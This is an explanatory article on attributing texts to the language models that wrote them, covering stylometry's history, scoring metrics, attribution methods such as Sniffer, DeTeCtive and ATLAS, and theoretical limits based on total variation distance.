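# Whether more capable language models become harder to attribute and fingerprint

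## What does it mean to attribute a text to a language model?

Language model attribution means working out which language model produced a given text, or which model is answering behind an online service. A language model is a program that writes by predicting text piece by piece; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Someone who finds a harmful text may want to know whose system wrote it, and a company that buys access to a model through a reseller may want to check that it gets the model it pays for. Researchers disagree about whether attribution becomes harder as models become more capable, partly because they use "attribute", "harder" and "capable" in several senses. A result that holds for one sense may not hold for another.

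### Stylometry

Attribution builds on an older discipline, stylometry, the measurement of writing style, which scholars have long used on documents of disputed authorship. Stylometry assumes that writers have habits, such as how long their sentences are or which small words they choose, that persist from one text to the next. The logician Augustus De Morgan suggested that average word length might identify an author. The American physicist T. C. Mendenhall ran an early test of this idea in *The Characteristic Curves of Composition* (1887), counting the letters in thousands of words by Dickens, Thackeray and John Stuart Mill.

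Average word length proved too crude a measure. Two successive batches of a thousand words from *Vanity Fair* averaged 4.507 and 4.508 letters a word, although one had many more four-letter words than the other. So Mendenhall plotted how many words had one letter, how many had two, and so on. He called the curve a "word-spectrum", after the bands of light by which a chemist recognises hydrogen. Mill's curve peaked at two letters, because he used so many prepositions, while those of Dickens and Thackeray peaked at three. The two novelists were much harder to tell apart, even with ten thousand words from each, and Mendenhall thought that a dependable curve would need a hundred thousand. He also saw that two very different curves are strong evidence against a common author, but that matching curves are weaker evidence for one, since different writers may happen to share a curve.

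Later work turned to function words, the small grammatical words that a writer picks without much thought. In the 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the *Federalist Papers* and found that Alexander Hamilton never wrote "whilst", James Madison never wrote "while", and Madison used "by" twice as often as Hamilton.

The best-known modern case of authorship attribution dates from 2013, when the *Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written the detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* under the name "Robert Galbraith". The newspaper consulted Patrick Juola of Duquesne University, among others. In *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, Juola describes cutting the novel into eleven sections and comparing each, on four features, with one book by Rowling and one by each of three other British crime writers. Rowling was the closest match on word lengths (in six of the eleven sections)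 and on pairs of adjacent words (in nine). She tied with Val McDermid on the hundred most common words. On sequences of four characters, McDermid was the closest match in eight sections and Rowling in three. Rowling was the only writer to finish in the top two on all four features.

A random author has an even chance of landing in the top two of four, so the chance of doing it on four independent tests is (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen. Juola, in *The Rowling Case*, a 2015 article, also calculated the risk of wrongly clearing the true author. If a test ranks the true author first 80% of the time, and second in 80% of the remaining cases, the true author makes the top two with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. The probability of doing so on all four tests is 0.96⁴, or about 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance of wrongly clearing Rowling. Both figures assume that the four tests are independent, and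 a reviewer of the article objected that they cannot be, since one mind produced all the features. Rowling confessed to being the author within a day of the newspaper's enquiry.

### Why a model has habits too

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model as a probability distribution over all possible sequences of tokens, so any text the model generates is a single draw from that distribution.

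Two models given the same prompt draw from different distributions. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model thirty times to name a random number between 1 and 100. GPT-4o mostly spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. The most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The amount of text matters as much for attributing models as it did for Mendenhall's novelists. A single 42 could easily come from either GPT-4o or Qwen3-Max, but thirty in a row would point firmly to Qwen3-Max.

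Bruckner traces such differences to how each model divides text into tokens, its training data, and post-training, the later stage that turns a pure text predictor (a base model) into an assistant. These differences are not necessarily large. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that the leading models share a basic architecture and much of their training data, and that no method could do better than guess if two models' outputs followed the same distribution. The distance between the distributions, often measured as total variation distance, limits how accurate any method can be. Sun and colleagues found that post-training alone can make a large difference. A classifier told the base and assistant versions of one small Qwen model apart 96.8% of the time, but its accuracy never reached 60% when it had to distinguish texts from a fixed model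 that differed only in the rule for drawing tokens.

Unintended regularities of this kind are a model's fingerprint, whereas a watermark is a signal the developer adds deliberately.

### What kind of answer

Detection means judging whether a human or a machine wrote a text, while attribution means identifying which model wrote it. Verification means checking whether a text or service really comes from the model it is claimed to come from. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), draws similar distinctions. In practice, a model can do much better at detection than at attribution. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested current models on both tasks in *Frontier models need only one text*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol correctly judged whether a human or a machine had written a document's prose about 93% of the time, but it named the right developer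 for only 23% of a separate set of machine-written texts.

An attribution can also be more or less specific. "Anthropic", "Claude" and "Claude Opus 5.5" may all be correct answers for the same text, but researchers define the middle level, the model "family", differently. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, define a family as all versions of a model, so GPT-3 and GPT-6 count as the same answer. Desai and colleagues use the term for a narrower product line such as Claude Opus, so the two groups' "family" accuracies are not comparable.

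Bruckner uses "attribution" in another sense, to mean tracing a model's descent. The company Deep Cogito built its model Cogito v2.1 on a base model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its one-word answers are most similar to those of three DeepSeek models. Whether "DeepSeek" is the right attribution depends on whether one wants to know what the model is made from or who is responsible for it. Bruckner also separates the checkpoint, one fixed set of trained weights, from the endpoint, a service that claims to run it. The same checkpoint may be sold under several names, and a buyer has only the seller's word for which checkpoint an endpoint runs.

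Attribution also depends on which candidates are considered. A closed set is certain to include the true source, while an open set may not. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, observe that most research on model attribution uses closed sets. In real cases the true source is seldom certain to be among the candidates, and a closed-set method will pick the nearest candidate even when none of them produced the text. Juola gives an example with human authors. In 2014 *Newsweek* claimed that an engineer called Dorian Nakamoto was Satoshi Nakamoto, the name under which Bitcoin's inventor had published. A stylometric comparison of him with several other suspects found that Neal King was the best match for the Bitcoin documents. That counted against the *Newsweek* story, but it was hardly evidence that King had written them, since billions of people had never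 been candidates.

### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of texts that a method attributes correctly. It means little without the chance level, the share that guessing would get right. With two equally common candidates, guessing is right for 50 texts in 100, so a method that gets 60 right is only slightly better than chance. The same accuracy with fifty equally common candidates is thirty times the chance level, because guessing would be right for only 2 texts in 100.

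Modarres and colleagues report that their classifier distinguished between two sizes of Llama 3.1 61% of the time, where chance was 50%. In another test, it identified the correct one of eight models from different families 56% of the time, even though a paraphrasing program had rewritten every text and the researchers had removed formatting and punctuation. The second score is lower, but it is much stronger evidence of a fingerprint because chance was only 12.5%.

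The chance baseline can be higher than one divided by the number of candidates when some candidates are more common than others. Bruckner assigned models to nineteen families with 59.5% accuracy. Picking a family uniformly at random would give about 5%, but 30 of the 163 models in the comparison belonged to the Qwen family, so always answering "Qwen" would score 18.4%, which Bruckner uses as the baseline.

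For detection, the most important number is often the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that a method wrongly labels as machine-written. If a machine wrote ten of 1,000 student essays, a detector that catches all ten and has a false-positive rate of 1% will also flag about ten essays that students wrote. About half of its flags will be wrong, even though its accuracy is 99%, the same as if it had labeled every essay human. The best detectors now have far lower false-positive rates on test collections. When Desai and colleagues ran two of them on 9,687 English texts by humans, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one.

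Attribution also produces false positives, which an average can hide. A method that always answers "OpenAI" identifies every OpenAI text correctly but also attributes everyone else's writing to OpenAI. Verification can accept an impostor or reject the genuine model, and a stricter threshold makes the first error rarer but the second more common. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two errors are equally frequent. Bruckner's full set of one-word questions had an equal error rate of 7.3%.

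### Harder in what sense

*Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) claims that attribution is getting harder because models are multiplying rapidly and their writing is becoming more sophisticated. Only the second reason concerns capability, since a larger number of candidate models would make attribution harder even if no model improved.

More capable models might be harder to detect, because their prose loses the tics that distinguished earlier models from humans. They might also be harder to tell from each other, if developers who train on similar data towards similar goals end up with models that write similarly. Desai and colleagues cite several studies from 2026 that report such a convergence. Either change could happen without the other. Models that all wrote like people might still differ from each other as human authors do; Mendenhall could tell Dickens from Mill by counting the letters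 in their words. Models might instead converge on a style that no human shares, and their text would then be easy to detect as machine-written but impossible to attribute to a particular model.

Finally, models may become harder to tell from their own predecessors. What counts as harder depends on whether the goal is to identify the version or only the family. If a new version writes almost exactly like the old one, nobody can say which of the two produced a text, but a method trained on the old version will still identify the family correctly. If the new version writes quite differently, anyone with samples of both can separate them, but the old method may no longer identify the family. Ko and colleagues tested for this second problem by training on the oldest of four versions in each family and testing on the other three. A poor score on that test is a sign that the versions differ, which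 is nearly the opposite of convergence.

### More capable by what measure

Researchers who want to relate attribution to capability need a way to measure capability, and the convenient measures do not agree. Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, suits comparisons within a family whose developer offers the same design in several sizes. Sun and colleagues used it to compare four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. It is little use for comparing models across companies, because developers of closed models generally keep the figure secret. It also misses any changes a developer makes without altering the model's size. In the Llama comparisons by Modarres and colleagues, the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 were slightly harder to separate (61%) than the 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (66%). The gap is small, but in that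 case a new release changed the writing at least as much as a ninefold difference in size.

Release date is public for nearly every model, but it is only a loose guide to ability because companies keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their flagships. An attributor will also have seen fewer examples of a newer model's writing, so a decline in accuracy over time may reflect unfamiliarity rather than the models' greater ability.

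Benchmark scores come closest to what people mean by capability, especially when an index combines many tests. Desai and colleagues use one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 61 of the 72 models in their detection experiment. This kind of index measures success at tasks, many of which have checkable answers, so a model can raise its score by getting better at mathematics while its prose stays the same. In that experiment, the index rated the models that did the detecting, and the more capable ones were better at it. An experiment that improves only the generators, the models whose texts need identifying, can therefore show attribution getting harder even when improvements in attributors are making it easier overall during the same period.

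## How do attribution methods work?

Someone who can query a model can choose questions that reveal patterns in its answers, as Bruckner did by asking for random numbers. Modarres and colleagues use the term passive attribution for cases where the attributor has only a finished text. They treat it as a problem of resolution, where how fine a distinction the attributor can draw depends on how similar the candidate models are and how much of the original writing remains. Passive methods fall into five groups. All of them compare the text with some record of how each candidate writes, which can range from a short table of word frequencies to what a frontier model has learned about competing models.

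### Counting words and other features

The simplest record is a table of how often each candidate uses certain words. The example below uses invented rates for three marker words in samples from two models, A and B. Suppose a text of unknown origin contains those words six times in total.

| Marker word | Model A, per 1,000 words | Model B, per 1,000 words | Times in the text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
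| however | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 × ln(4/2) = +2.08 |
| crucial | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 × ln(1/5) = −1.61 |
| perhaps | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 × ln(3/1) = +2.20 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 6 | +2.67 |

Each occurrence of a marker word multiplies the odds in favour of A by A's rate divided by B's. "However" is twice as common in A's writing, so three occurrences multiply the odds by 2³, or 8. Markers make up 8 of every 1,000 words for both models, so the other 992 don't change the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the sum, here 2.67, is the log-likelihood ratio. Since e^2.67 is about 14.4, this combination of words is about 14.4 times as likely under A as under B.

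The probability that A wrote the text also depends on how likely A was to be the source before we read it. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the rule that Mosteller and Wallace applied to the *Federalist Papers*, which multiplies the odds before reading the text by the likelihood ratio to get the odds afterward. If A and B were equally likely sources beforehand, the odds are 14.4 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 94%. But if B produces nineteen of every twenty texts in circulation, the odds for A are only 14.4/19, or 0.76 to 1, and B is still the better guess. A text twice as long with the same word rates would square the ratio to 207, and the odds would then favour A by 11 to 1 even with B's head start. With enough good markers the starting odds hardly matter, which is why Mosteller and Wallace spent most of their effort on estimating the likelihoods.

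They attributed all twelve disputed papers to Madison. Their success took a lot of hand-tuning, though, and *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Testing Authorship* (2019) reports finding no other authorship study that copied their way of eliminating words or modelling word counts.

The toy calculation also assumes that words occur independently, which is why statisticians call this kind of classifier "naive" Bayes. But an essay that contains "crucial" once is more likely to contain it again, so counting each repetition as fresh evidence makes the calculation overconfident. *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions* (2011) makes the same assumption for 63 function words. Its score penalises a justice for each word whose share of the judgment differs from that justice's average, but less so if the justice's use of that word varies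 a lot. The naive classifier did well, but a linear classifier, which fits the weights of all the words together, generally did better. Success rates reached 90%.

Attribution methods can use features other than words. In *Neural Authorship Attribution*, Kumarage and Liu (2023) measured sixty, including sentence length, the frequency of each part of speech, vocabulary richness, punctuation and paragraph length. They generated a thousand news articles with each of several models and trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. They reported F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of a source's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that source. The sixty features scored about 0.90 at separating GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. On three open models, they scored 0.74 for GPT-NeoX, 0.71 for Llama 1 and 0.86 for Llama 2, compared with 0.31,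 0.35 and 0.54 for word counts.

Feature counting takes little compute, needs only sample texts from each candidate, and lets anyone check which habits decided the answer. It fails when two candidates have nearly the same habits, as GPT-NeoX and Llama 1 did, and when something other than the author changes the counts. Kumarage and Liu used only news articles to hold the genre constant, so their scores do not show how well the same classifier would do on essays or emails. Short texts are also a problem because the result depends on a handful of words. If an editor replaced both instances of "perhaps" in the toy text with a neutral word, the ratio would drop from 14.4 to 1.6.

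### Scoring the text with another model

A second group of methods measures how predictable the text is to another language model, whose weights the investigator has. This scoring model reads the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6.

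Many detectors reduce a text to an average or a similar number, such as the average rank of the actual token in the scoring model's list of likely continuations. One number may be enough to separate human from machine text, but it works poorly for telling many sources apart, because several models can easily have the same average. *MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on essays by humans and six models. Average rank had an F-score of 0.21 at naming the source, compared with 0.93 for a fine-tuned classifier of the kind in the next group.

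Binoculars, a detector from 2024, is more refined but still produces a single number. It uses two closely related scoring models and divides the text's average surprisal under one by how surprising, on average, one model's predictions are to the other. This is meant to correct for passages that are hard for any model to predict. Ko and colleagues trained a classifier on the Binoculars score to attribute texts to one of five model families, and it was correct for 46% of texts under the easiest conditions.

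*GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023) instead measures how surprisal is spread through a text. For example, three four-token texts with surprisals of 2, 2, 2, 2; 0, 4, 0, 4; and 0, 0, 4, 4 all have a mean of 2. The variance is 0 for the first and 4 for the other two, which differ in their average jump between neighbouring tokens (4 for the second and 1.33 for the third). GPT-who computes the mean, the variance, the average jump and the average squared jump, using the 2019 model GPT2-XL as its scorer. It also finds the most even and the least even stretch of twenty tokens and keeps all forty surprisals from those two stretches as separate numbers. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per number for each source, then uses the resulting 44 numbers to attribute the text.

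GPT-who is inspired by a theory that people spread information evenly as they speak or write. In the experiments, however, information was spread less evenly in human text than in machine text. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's probabilities don't approximate human expectations well. The statistics depend on which model scores the text, so another model might give different results. On essays by several OpenAI models, GPT-who had an average F-score of 0.84, well above human experts (0.52) but below a fine-tuned classifier (0.91).

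Several scoring models can reveal more than one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs*, built a tool called Sniffer around four open models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Llama. They expected the four to agree more closely about human text than about text that one of them, or a relative, had written. The models divide text into tokens differently, so Sniffer first converts the scores to a common list of words, averaging where a word spans several tokens. It also adjusts for the fact that some models assign higher probabilities in general. For each of the six pairs of models it then computes

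pctᵢⱼ = (number of words with a lower log-likelihood under model i than under model j) ÷ (number of words in the text)

and two correlations between the models' word-by-word scores. With each model's overall score, that makes 4 + 6 + 12 = 22 numbers per text, which a linear classifier maps to a source.

Because the classifier has only 22 inputs, it needs few examples. Sniffer chose correctly among five sources 86% of the time when trained on all the data and 78% when trained on 1% of it. It could also trace text to ChatGPT, which was not a scoring model, from the pattern of agreement among the four scoring models. It did worst on human writing, recognising only 60% of it.

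Access to the source model improves attribution. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues added GPT-3 as a fifth scorer, which was possible because OpenAI's service returned token probabilities, and accuracy rose from 68% to 76%. A developer can therefore trace its own model's output better than outsiders can, at least with this method. Outsiders need open models similar enough to the source for their disagreements to be informative. Li and colleagues also found Llama harder to trace than GPT-2, even though both were among the scorers, and concluded that stronger models are harder to trace. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in much besides strength.

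### Training an encoder to name the source

The classifiers that beat GPT-who and the rank statistic learn their own features. They start from an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) instead of continuing it. RoBERTa, the usual choice for years, produces 768 numbers. A final layer converts the embedding into one probability for each candidate source. During fine-tuning, the training program feeds the network a text with a known source, computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to that source, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Sun and colleagues used this approach, with a single linear layer on top of a larger encoder.

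Contrastive training works on the embeddings directly, by pulling texts from the same source together and pushing the others apart. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, treat each model as an author with relatives. A text should be most similar to others by the same model, then to those by the same company's other models, then to any machine text, and least similar to human text. At each of these levels, training minimises

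loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the text's average similarity to the texts that should be close, each s⁻ is its similarity to one that should be further away, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. With τ = 0.07, an average similarity of 0.6 to the right texts and 0.5 to a single wrong one gives a loss of 0.21. If training pushes the wrong one down to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.003. A separate human-or-machine classifier adds its own loss during training.

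DeTeCtive compares a new text's embedding with a database of embeddings from known sources and labels the text by a vote among the nearest ones. The user can add examples from a new model or genre to the database without retraining the encoder. In Guo and colleagues' tests of detection, adding such examples raised average recall (the mean of the shares of human and machine texts correctly labelled) from 82.6% to 89.6% on unfamiliar genres, but only from 92.2% to 93.0% on unfamiliar models. Contrastive training made little difference to attribution in their experiments. On a collection of news articles with nineteen machine sources, DeTeCtive was 82.8% accurate, compared with 81.7% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

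These methods need many labelled examples. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa did worse than Sniffer with little data but better with plenty. Stronger encoders have reduced the number of examples needed. In tests by Ko and colleagues, three of four encoder methods reached 95% or more with 1,000 texts per family, though the fourth reached only 49%.

It is harder to control what these networks learn, because they can use any clue that separates the labels, even one that has little to do with a model's style. In Li and colleagues' data, the GPT-3 texts came from a few fixed instructions, and the researchers suspect that RoBERTa learned to recognise the results of those instructions. Even carefully matched data can contain such shortcuts. Ko and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and length limits, yet Claude's texts averaged 199 words and Mistral's 162. A classifier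 could rely on that difference and then misattribute a longer article written by Mistral.

These classifiers also assume a closed set, since their probabilities always add up to one across the known sources. *FAID* (2025) points to a related gap in DeTeCtive, which has no category for texts that a person and a model wrote together.

### Training one language model per family

Like the toy example, Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, estimates how probable the text would be if each candidate had written it, but it replaces the table of word frequencies with a language model for each family. The researchers hoped this would make the method less dependent on shortcuts. A classifier can ignore most of a text once it has found a clue that separates the labels, but a model that has to predict a family's writing must account for every token.

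Training a separate large model for each family would be expensive, so ATLAS shares almost everything between them. It works as follows.

1. Start with an ordinary open language model, the backbone, and freeze its weights. The main version uses Qwen2.5-7B.

2. Give each family k two small sets of trainable numbers. One is a prefix eₖ, a list of 3,584 numbers that goes in front of the text like an invisible first token. The other is a matrix Bₖ, which belongs to a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) update, a cheap way to change a large model's behaviour. For each weight matrix W in the model's attention layers, family k uses

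   Wₖ = W + BₖA

The matrix A compresses the layer's input to sixteen numbers, and Bₖ expands them. All families share A, but each has its own Bₖ. With five families, there are about 25 million trainable parameters, or 0.33% of the model.

3. Train on texts of known origin. For a text of n tokens from family k, switch on that family's condition cₖ = (eₖ, Bₖ) and minimise the average surprisal

   loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, cₖ)

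   The label only determines which condition to switch on. At no point does the training reward the system for naming the source.

4. To attribute a new text, run it through the model once under each condition. This gives a probability pₖₜ for every family k and every token t.

5. Compare the families token by token. Family k's score on token t is

   rₖₜ(T) = ∏ⱼ≠ₖ min(pₖₜ / pⱼₜ, 1)^(1/T)

   which multiplies together one ratio for each rival family j. Where family k gives the token a higher probability than the rival does, the ratio would exceed 1, and the formula clips it to 1. A family that gives the token the highest probability of all therefore scores exactly 1, however large its lead. Written with log-likelihoods ℓ = log p, the same score is exp(−(1/T) Σⱼ≠ₖ max(ℓⱼₜ − ℓₖₜ, 0)).

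6. Average the scores over all tokens and over four values of T, a "temperature" that softens the ratios as it rises:

   Rₖ = ¼ Σ_T (1/n) Σₜ rₖₜ(T), for T = 1, 2, 4 and 8

7. Name the family with the largest Rₖ. This is the "argmax" of the scores.

Clipping prevents any single token in a text of n tokens from changing a family's average by more than 1/n. Suppose there are only two families and a text of ten tokens. Nine tokens are twice as probable under family A as under family B, but the tenth is a thousand times as probable under B. Multiplying the plain ratios, as in the toy example, gives 2⁹ = 512 in favour of A and 1,000 in favour of B, so B wins because of one token. With clipping and T = 1, A scores 1 on nine tokens and 0.001 on the other, for an average of 0.90, while B scores 0.5 on nine tokens and 1 on the other, for an average of 0.55. After averaging over all four temperatures,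 A still leads by 0.92 to 0.77.

Clipping discards evidence, but it can help because the trained conditions only approximate each family's true distribution. If they matched it exactly, the unclipped likelihood ratio would be the better guide, and a token a thousand times as probable under B should outweigh nine mild hints to the contrary. The approximations are worst on rare names, odd formatting and the habits of versions that were not in the training data, so an extreme ratio there may reflect errors in the approximation more than who wrote the text. Ko and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Clipping made a difference of less than one percentage point on familiar model versions, but it added 4.6 points on versions released after those in the training data, and 5.1 points when the subject matter was new as well.

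ATLAS needs sample texts from every family, but fewer than the encoder methods do. Trained on 1,000 texts per family, it was more accurate on later versions than the best encoder method trained on 30,000. It needs a backbone with open weights and must run each text through it once per candidate family, so the computation for each attribution rises with the number of families. Its scores can also point to the teacher of a distilled model. ATLAS still assumes a closed set of families, and Ko and colleagues leave texts from other families, and texts with both human and machine authors, to future work.

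### Asking a frontier model

The last method is to ask a language model directly, which requires no additional training, sample texts or list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave a frontier model a single text and asked it to name the developer, family and exact version of the model that wrote it. The frontier model had no web access or other tools, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

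The prompt also told the attributor to list each telling feature with an exact quotation, the model it pointed to, how strong the evidence was and why. The attributor then weighed these observations, named the decisive ones, and gave an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Asking for reasons may also improve the answers. In a separate task, GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether a person or a machine had thought of a text's ideas. The same format raised its accuracy by more than ten points on texts in which a machine had put a person's ideas into words.

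Since there is no list, the attributor can name any model it has learned about, but no others. This leads to two typical mistakes. When the source is a recent release, the attributor tends to name an older model from the same developer. When the source comes from a less familiar developer, the attributor often names a model from a famous one. Desai and colleagues could partly diagnose the second mistake from the attributors' explanations. For most of the texts by open models that the attributors wrongly assigned to Claude, they cited few of the traits they usually gave as evidence for Claude, which suggests that Claude was a default answer. For texts by two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, they did cite those traits, which suggests that the texts really resembled Claude's.

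Users of this method cannot fill such gaps by adding examples to a database or training another condition, as they can with DeTeCtive or ATLAS. Sample texts in the prompt might help, but Desai and colleagues deliberately left them out to see what the models could do unaided. Otherwise, users have to wait for a newer attributor, whose training data will include more writing by and about the models that its predecessor could not recognize.

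## What does theory predict as models improve?

An attributor may name the wrong model because it overlooked evidence in the text or because the text did not contain enough. A better attributor can correct only the first kind of error. Statistical theory gives an exact limit on how accurate any attributor can be with the evidence a text contains.

### Total variation distance

The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the candidates. For two sources P and Q it is

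TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where x runs over every possible text. The distance is 0 if both sources give every text the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) uses an equivalent definition, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event. Suppose model A opens its answers with "Sure" 50% of the time, "Certainly" 30% and "Yes" 20%, while B's shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The distance between their openings is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, which is also the gap for the event "the answer opens with Sure".

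The best possible method picks whichever source gives the text the higher probability. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives its error rate when the two sources are equally likely beforehand:

lowest possible error = ½ (1 − TV)

The highest possible accuracy is therefore ½ (1 + TV), or 60% for someone who sees only the openings above. Studying A and B more closely would not raise this limit, because an answer that opens with "Sure" could come from either.

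The formula also implies that if a method reaches accuracy a on equal numbers of texts from two sources, their distance is at least 2a − 1. The classifier that separated the base and assistant versions of a small Qwen model was 96.8% accurate, so their distance is at least 0.936. But low accuracy does not prove that two sources are close, since a better method might separate them.

### A ceiling on detection

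Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this limit into a warning about detectors. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For every detector,

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The bound follows from the definition of TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. One such event is "the detector flags this text", so the share of machine texts that a detector flags can exceed its false-positive rate, the share of human texts it flags, by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible share of flagged machine texts over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula.

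| TV | Highest AUROC | Highest accuracy | Most machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 94.5% | 90% |

The last column matters most for accusations of cheating. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones, a detector needs a distance of at least 0.89. A distance of 0.5 is too small for that, even though the corresponding AUROC of 0.875 may look good.

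The formula holds for any two distributions, so it does not by itself connect detection with capability. To make that connection, Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate human text more closely, and they offer two experiments as support. In the first, they trained small neural networks of an older design on artificial three-token sequences whose true distribution they knew, and the larger networks came closer to it. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, a collection of web pages, and the distance again fell with size. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups to make the second calculation feasible. Merging tokens cannot increase the distance, so their estimates are lower limits, and the true distances might change with size in a different way.

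*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) shows that, at a fixed false-positive rate, the chance of missing a machine-generated text shrinks exponentially with its length. The rate of shrinkage is the average surprisal of human text under the model (its cross-entropy) minus the entropy of human text itself. This difference is smaller for a model that predicts human text better, so its output is harder to detect. The argument is sound for base models, which are trained to predict human text.

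### More text, more evidence

In reply, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, pointed out that an investigator often has more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. The relevant distance is then between the distributions of whole collections, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, provided that the distance for a single sample is above zero. If that distance is δ and the target AUROC is ε, the number of samples needed is

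n = Ω( (1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − ε)) )

where Ω means "at least of the order of" and hides a constant factor. For an AUROC of 0.9, the expression in brackets is 230 when δ is 0.1 and 921 when δ is 0.05, so halving the distance quadruples the samples.

This growth applies to the hard case, where two sources differ slightly everywhere. Suppose instead that one machine text in ten contains a phrase no human writes, and that the sources are otherwise identical. The distance is again 0.1, but the chance that 44 machine texts all lack the phrase is only 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, so a rare but unmistakable habit identifies a model from fewer texts than a slight difference everywhere does.

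In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged texts in pairs. If its scores were roughly normal, doubling the evidence would have raised 73% only to about 81%, so some of the gain probably had another cause. Their basic formula for the number of samples needed assumes that the samples are independent and come from a single source. Sentences from one essay share a topic, so they are not independent, and a second theorem raises the number needed in such cases. An account whose owner writes some posts and generates the rest violates the single-source assumption.

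Schnell notes that the two results are compatible because one concerns how close the distributions are and the other concerns how much evidence someone has. A teacher with a single short essay is still subject to the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues described. Someone investigating a live service can also choose prompts on which the candidate models differ most. Schnell shows that choosing each prompt based on earlier answers can never make the best possible test worse.

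### From detection to attribution

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For models A and B and human writing H,

TV(A, B) ≤ TV(A, H) + TV(H, B)

Two models that both approach human writing must also approach each other, so attribution would become harder along with detection. For example, if each model's texts are within 0.05 of human writing in total variation distance, the two models are within 0.1 of each other, and no method can tell their individual texts apart more than 55% of the time.

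However, the inequality sets no limit once each model is 0.5 from human writing, because the distance between them can then be as high as 1, the maximum. Current models seem to be much further from human writing than that. If the test used equal numbers of human and machine texts, GPT-6.1 Sol's detection accuracy of about 93% would imply an average distance of at least 0.86 between human writing and the models in the test. If those models are converging with one another, as several studies from 2026 report, the cause cannot simply be that they have all come close to human writing.

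### Does a more capable model write more like a person?

Post-training makes the assumption of Sadasivan and colleagues doubtful. It rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a check, but does not require them to be as varied as human answers. Suppose people open a certain kind of letter in ten ways, each equally common, and an assistant always uses the same one. A person could have written any of its openings, yet its distance from human openings is 0.9. A second assistant that settles on the same opening is at distance 0 from the first, while one that settles on another is at distance 1. A model can therefore write good, human-like prose and still be easy to detect. Attributing the detected text to a particular model can be trivial or impossible, depending on whether other models settle on the same choices.

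Even training a model on a particular kind of human writing does not necessarily make its own writing of that kind hard to detect. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) included GPT-NeoX Erebus, a model trained on stories and novels, because they expected its fiction to be hard to tell from human fiction. With false positives held to 1%, their test caught 99% of its stories and 92% of its continuations of Wikipedia passages. This pattern is the opposite of what they expected, though the test used the model's own token probabilities, which outsiders often lack.

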